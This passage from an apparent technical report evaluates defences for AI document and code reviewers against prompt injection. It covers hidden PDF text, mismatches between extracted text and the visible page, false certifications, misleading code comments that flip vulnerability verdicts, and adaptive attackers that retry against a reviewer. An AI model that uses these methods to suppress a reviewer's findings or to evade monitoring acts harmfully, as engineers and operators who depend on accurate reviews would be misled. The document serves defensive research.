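A correct entry shows that the reader copied the text, but not that the reader assessed it. A reader could copy the altered limit from section 212 and still call it sound. The entry is useful anyway, because the program can compare the number with an earlier draft or a published standard without relying on the reader's opinion.

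In a spot check, a program picks sections at random and sends each to a fresh, isolated reader, and the operator compares the new entries with the original ones. This works well against widespread skipping. If the first reader invented its entries for 60 of the 300 sections, a sample of 15 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If it suppressed a flag only on section 212, the sample would include that section 5% of the time. The program should choose the sections after the report is final, so that nobody can move the sabotage to a section it will not check.

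## Making the reader itself harder to hijack

Extra readers and spot checks limit the damage after a payload has worked. An operator can also try to stop the payload from reaching the reader, or make the reader less likely to follow it. Software extracts the text of a report before the reader sees it, and a detector may screen that text. If a payload gets through, the reader's instructions and training affect how it responds.

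### Comparing the extracted text with the page

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that finds hidden payloads by comparing a document's extracted text with the visible page. The tool first searches the text for passages resembling ten phrases typical of payloads. For each match, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should appear and runs text recognition on it. If the suspicious words are missing from the recognized text, the tool reports them as hidden.

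Murray tried the tool on 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and preprints, and it found the prompt in every one. But he had found many of these documents by searching the web for typical injection phrases, some nearly identical to those on the tool's list, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch prompts worded differently. On 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025, the tool raised only three alarms, all false. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or the tool missed them.

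The method in the paper *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) combined the same comparison with rules for spotting instructions, and it correctly classified ten clean and ten manipulated papers. With so few papers, a method that misses a quarter of payloads would still catch all ten manipulated papers about one time in 18.

Deleting hidden text doesn't remove every difference between what a PDF shows a person and what extraction software reads. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 ways to create such a difference. In some of them, the page is fully visible but the software extracts different words or puts them in a different order, so a filter for hidden text can't help. Such filters can also miss hidden text. The one extraction program they tested that advertises them suppressed only three of 11 methods of hiding text.

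In the running example, the page could show the altered safety limit in section 212 while the extracted text contained the correct one. The reader would find nothing wrong, and engineers using the printed report would follow the altered limit. The attacker would need no payload, so resistance to injection would not help the reader. This is an inference from Liu and Ming's results, since they did not test document review.

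The researchers sent their PDFs to seven commercial AI services. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods for hiding text worked on each service, and the models usually treated the hidden text as ordinary content. The same 15 methods worked on three Anthropic models of different ability, which suggests that the software preparing the file matters more than the strength of the model. The hidden texts were harmless claims, so these figures show how often a model receives and believes hidden text, not how often it obeys an instruction in it.

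Comparing every page is slow. Making page images and running text recognition took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per academic paper, while a scanner that looks only for suspicious structures in the file took under 0.3 seconds. The scanner's strongest warnings about fonts appeared in 6.8% of academic papers, and all 30 that Liu and Ming checked by hand were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a full comparison, not to reject files.

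### Giving the reader page images

An operator who relies on page images to keep out hidden text needs to be sure that the AI service uses them. Google's Gemini 3 web chat seemed to use page images in most of Liu and Ming's tests. None of the 25 methods worked on documents of one, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages with the manipulated page at the end.

Liu and Ming infer that the service switches to extracted text for long documents, possibly to save money. It doesn't notify the user. A report of 300 sections could easily exceed 120 pages, so an operator who tested the service on a short sample would expect protection that the full report does not get. Converting the report to images before sending it would avoid relying on the service to do so.

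A visible payload, such as a false certification in section 40, appears in both the document's text and its image, so neither reading the image nor comparing the two stops it.

### Removing comments and unsupported claims

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes attackers using code comments to mislead AI reviewers. An operator can remove all comments without changing how the program runs, but when Thornton tried this as a defence, the weaker models found fewer flaws. He attributes this to the loss of helpful context.

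The best of Thornton's four defences was to run an ordinary scanning program on the code and have the models check its findings. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the flaws they had missed before. The test favoured this defence because Thornton had already confirmed that scanning programs could detect every flaw in his collection.

Thornton used fixed comments, whereas *ALIBI* tested an attacker that revises its comments. The attacker, an AI, wrote code with a real flaw and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. On 125 flaws of one common type, the attack changed the verdict to harmless more than 90% of the time with each of four AI detectors. This experiment directly measures how often an attack suppresses findings, which few other injection experiments do.

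The attacker could read each detector's explanation and had up to 60 attempts per flaw, so the result doesn't mean a single comment usually works. If the attempts were independent and each had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 60 would succeed 91% of the time. An operator can make this attack harder by keeping the reviewer's explanations from the document's author and limiting how often the author can resubmit.

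One of the four detectors, VulTrial, has several GPT-4o agents debate possible flaws before a review board decides. The attack also succeeded against VulTrial more than 90% of the time. This is close to the missing experiment on payloads in a judged debate, but *ALIBI* did not compare VulTrial with a single GPT-4o reader under the same attack, so it is unclear whether debate reduced the attack's effect.

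*ALIBI* also tested defences. Instructions to distrust all comments gave only limited protection. Two other methods helped substantially more:

- A separate run of the detector analyses the code without comments. The detector then sees the full code together with that earlier analysis.
- Another AI checks each comment and removes it if the visible code cannot confirm its claim.

The first method is hard to apply to a report because a report's claims are not separate from its content the way comments are. The closest equivalent might be a reader that receives only the tables and numerical limits and records its findings before it sees the surrounding text. It would not see the certification in section 40 before recording its findings, but it might also miss the explanation of which limit applies to which component.

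The second method could delete evidence. Suppose section 95 states that a component failed in a test below the limit given in section 212. This statement shows that the limit is wrong, but the report may contain nothing to confirm it, so a filter might remove it along with the false certification. The filtering AI also has to read the payload, which might influence what it removes. An operator who uses such a filter should keep the original report and give both debaters a list of the removed passages.

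### Detectors in front of the reader

A detector tries to recognise a payload before the reader sees it. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) compared detectors on 2,919 computer-generated PDFs, 973 of which contained hidden payloads. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the payloads. A detector that also used the file's structure missed two payloads and raised 78 false alarms on the 1,946 harmless files.

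Half of those harmless files were variants of the same documents as the injected ones, made to be hard to tell apart from them. The detector was 95.9% accurate on these matched files, which implies that all 78 false alarms came from them, a rate of 8%. An operator's false-alarm rate would therefore depend on how many harmless files resemble injected ones.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when payloads are rare. If 1% of incoming documents contain a payload, roughly the rate in Zhang and colleagues' résumés, then at this test's overall false-alarm rate of 4%, only about one alarm in five would be real.

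The detector was much less reliable on some hiding methods that were not in its training data. For one of them, it rated the injected file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. All the documents were one page long, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. Another detector got a perfect score, but partly by recognising traces left by the software that made the test files.

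Gharami and colleagues propose a different check, in which the operator makes small changes to a document and sees whether the AI's output changes unusually often. Their reported results do not include this check. It might reveal a payload that silences the reader in only some versions of a report, but if the payload worked in every version, the output would look stable.

### Separating instructions from data

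Thornton describes several ways developers have tried to separate instructions from data. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model to prioritize the operator's instructions over any in the data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions, and its developers reported attack success rates of about 0%. Thornton thinks such training may help explain why recent models resisted his comments, but he did not test this.

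Attack success rates that were low in fixed tests have often risen once attackers adapted to the defence. According to Gharami and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested separation alongside other defences in RobustJudge, a system for attacking AI judges. Across the whole study they used 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and several small open models. They compared the defences on judges that scored translations:

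| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 60% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 28% | 43% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Applies the same check to shorter stretches | 22% | 40% |
| AI detector | Asks another model whether the text is an attack | 27% | 67% |
| Re-tokenization | Splits the text into different tokens | 17% | 30% |
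| Delimiters | Puts markers around the text | 61% | 93% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the judge's task after the text | 64% | 92% |
| Warning | Adds a caution to the judge's instructions | 62% | 93% |
| Adapted StruQ | Separates instructions and data with reserved markers | 60% | 84% |

The last column shows the share of harmless answers that the three detection methods accepted and, for the other methods, how well the judge preserved its normal scores. The success rate without a defence is calculated from the published reductions.

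No defence both stopped most attacks and left the judge working normally. The perplexity filter did about as well as discarding answers at random. It cut successful attacks from 60% to 28%, so 46% of the attacks that would have worked still did, but it accepted only 43% of harmless answers. The AI detector was better at telling attacks from harmless answers, though it rejected a third of the harmless ones.

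Delimiters, repetition and warnings preserved normal performance but did not reduce the attack success rate. Li and colleagues tested only StruQ's formatting. The original method also trains the model to follow only the operator's part of the input, so their weak result is not a fair test of it. The StruQ comparison also started from a higher attack success rate without defenses, about 66%, so StruQ lowered the rate by roughly six points.

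It is hard to tell from RobustJudge's success rates how often attacks would lead to wrong decisions. For scores, RobustJudge counts an attack as successful if it causes any increase, however small, that a real improvement in the answer doesn't explain. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time by this measure but usually changed its scores only a little. None of the tests counted missing flags, and none of the attackers knew which defence the judge was using.

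The choice of instructions sometimes mattered more than these added defences. Under one attack, a small Mistral model acting as the judge picked the wrong translation in 38% of comparisons with one set of instructions and 96% with another. Li and colleagues then searched for a better set and reduced the rate to 14%. Both the worst and the best instructions had the judge write its own answer first, so that step alone can't explain the improvement. An operator would have to test the exact instructions given to the reviewer.

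Separating instructions from data does little against a false certification, because a certification is a claim, not an instruction. If developers train a reader by rewarding it for giving the same output with and without a payload, they also reward it for not reporting the payload. A better target would be for the reader to raise the same flags it would raise without the payload, plus one for the payload itself. No experiment has tested this.

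### Limiting what the reader may do

Operators often reduce the harm from injections by restricting an agent's permissions. An agent that cannot make payments cannot pay a fraudulent bill, whatever it reads. This helps little when the harm is an omission, because a reader with no tools can still fail to flag section 212.

A few restrictions are still useful. Giving a reader a read-only copy prevents it from altering the report, and blocking messages between readers prevents it from passing the payload on. But neither restriction makes a reader more likely to report what it finds.

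The same distinction matters when an operator chooses a model by its published robustness. Many tests of agents, including those by Korgul, Dziemian and their colleagues, mainly measure unauthorised actions. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, may report an attack success rate of this kind, but the operator cannot tell from that rate how often the model would drop a finding.

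A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Developers can easily recognise an unexpected payment as a failure, so they can train against it. A missing flag is harder to train against because they can recognise it only if they already know about the flaw. This is an inference, since no published test appears to compare the two rates for the same model and payloads.

### Testing a defended reviewer

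A fair test of a defence would measure how often the reader still finds flaws as well as how often attacks succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter cuts the payload's success rate in the running example from 20% to 10%, but also removes context, so that a reader that hasn't been hijacked finds the flaw only 80% of the time.

| | Payload succeeds | Undisturbed reader finds the flaw | Flaw missed without a payload | Flaw missed with a payload |
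|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 90% | 10% | 28% |
| Filter | 10% | 80% | 20% | 28% |

The filter would halve the payload's success rate. But compared with a reader without the filter, the reader would miss as many flaws under attack and twice as many when there was no payload. A test that reported only the payload's success rate would leave out both of these results.

The researchers would run the reviewer with and without the defence on four kinds of document: those with only a flaw, only a payload, both, or neither. For each kind, they would count correct flags, false flags and reports of the payload. Documents with only a payload would show whether the reviewer reports the tampering without inventing a flaw. Documents with neither would show how much of the judge's time the defence wastes.

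The test should use full-length files and the same conversion software as the real review, because a defence that works on pasted text may fail on a PDF. The payloads should include visible claims as well as hidden instructions.

The attackers should know the defence and have a stated number of attempts. Reporting the miss rate after one, ten and 60 attempts would let an operator choose the figure that fits its situation. An outside supplier who submits a single report may have only one attempt, while an AI author that can run its own copy of the reviewer could make thousands before submitting anything.
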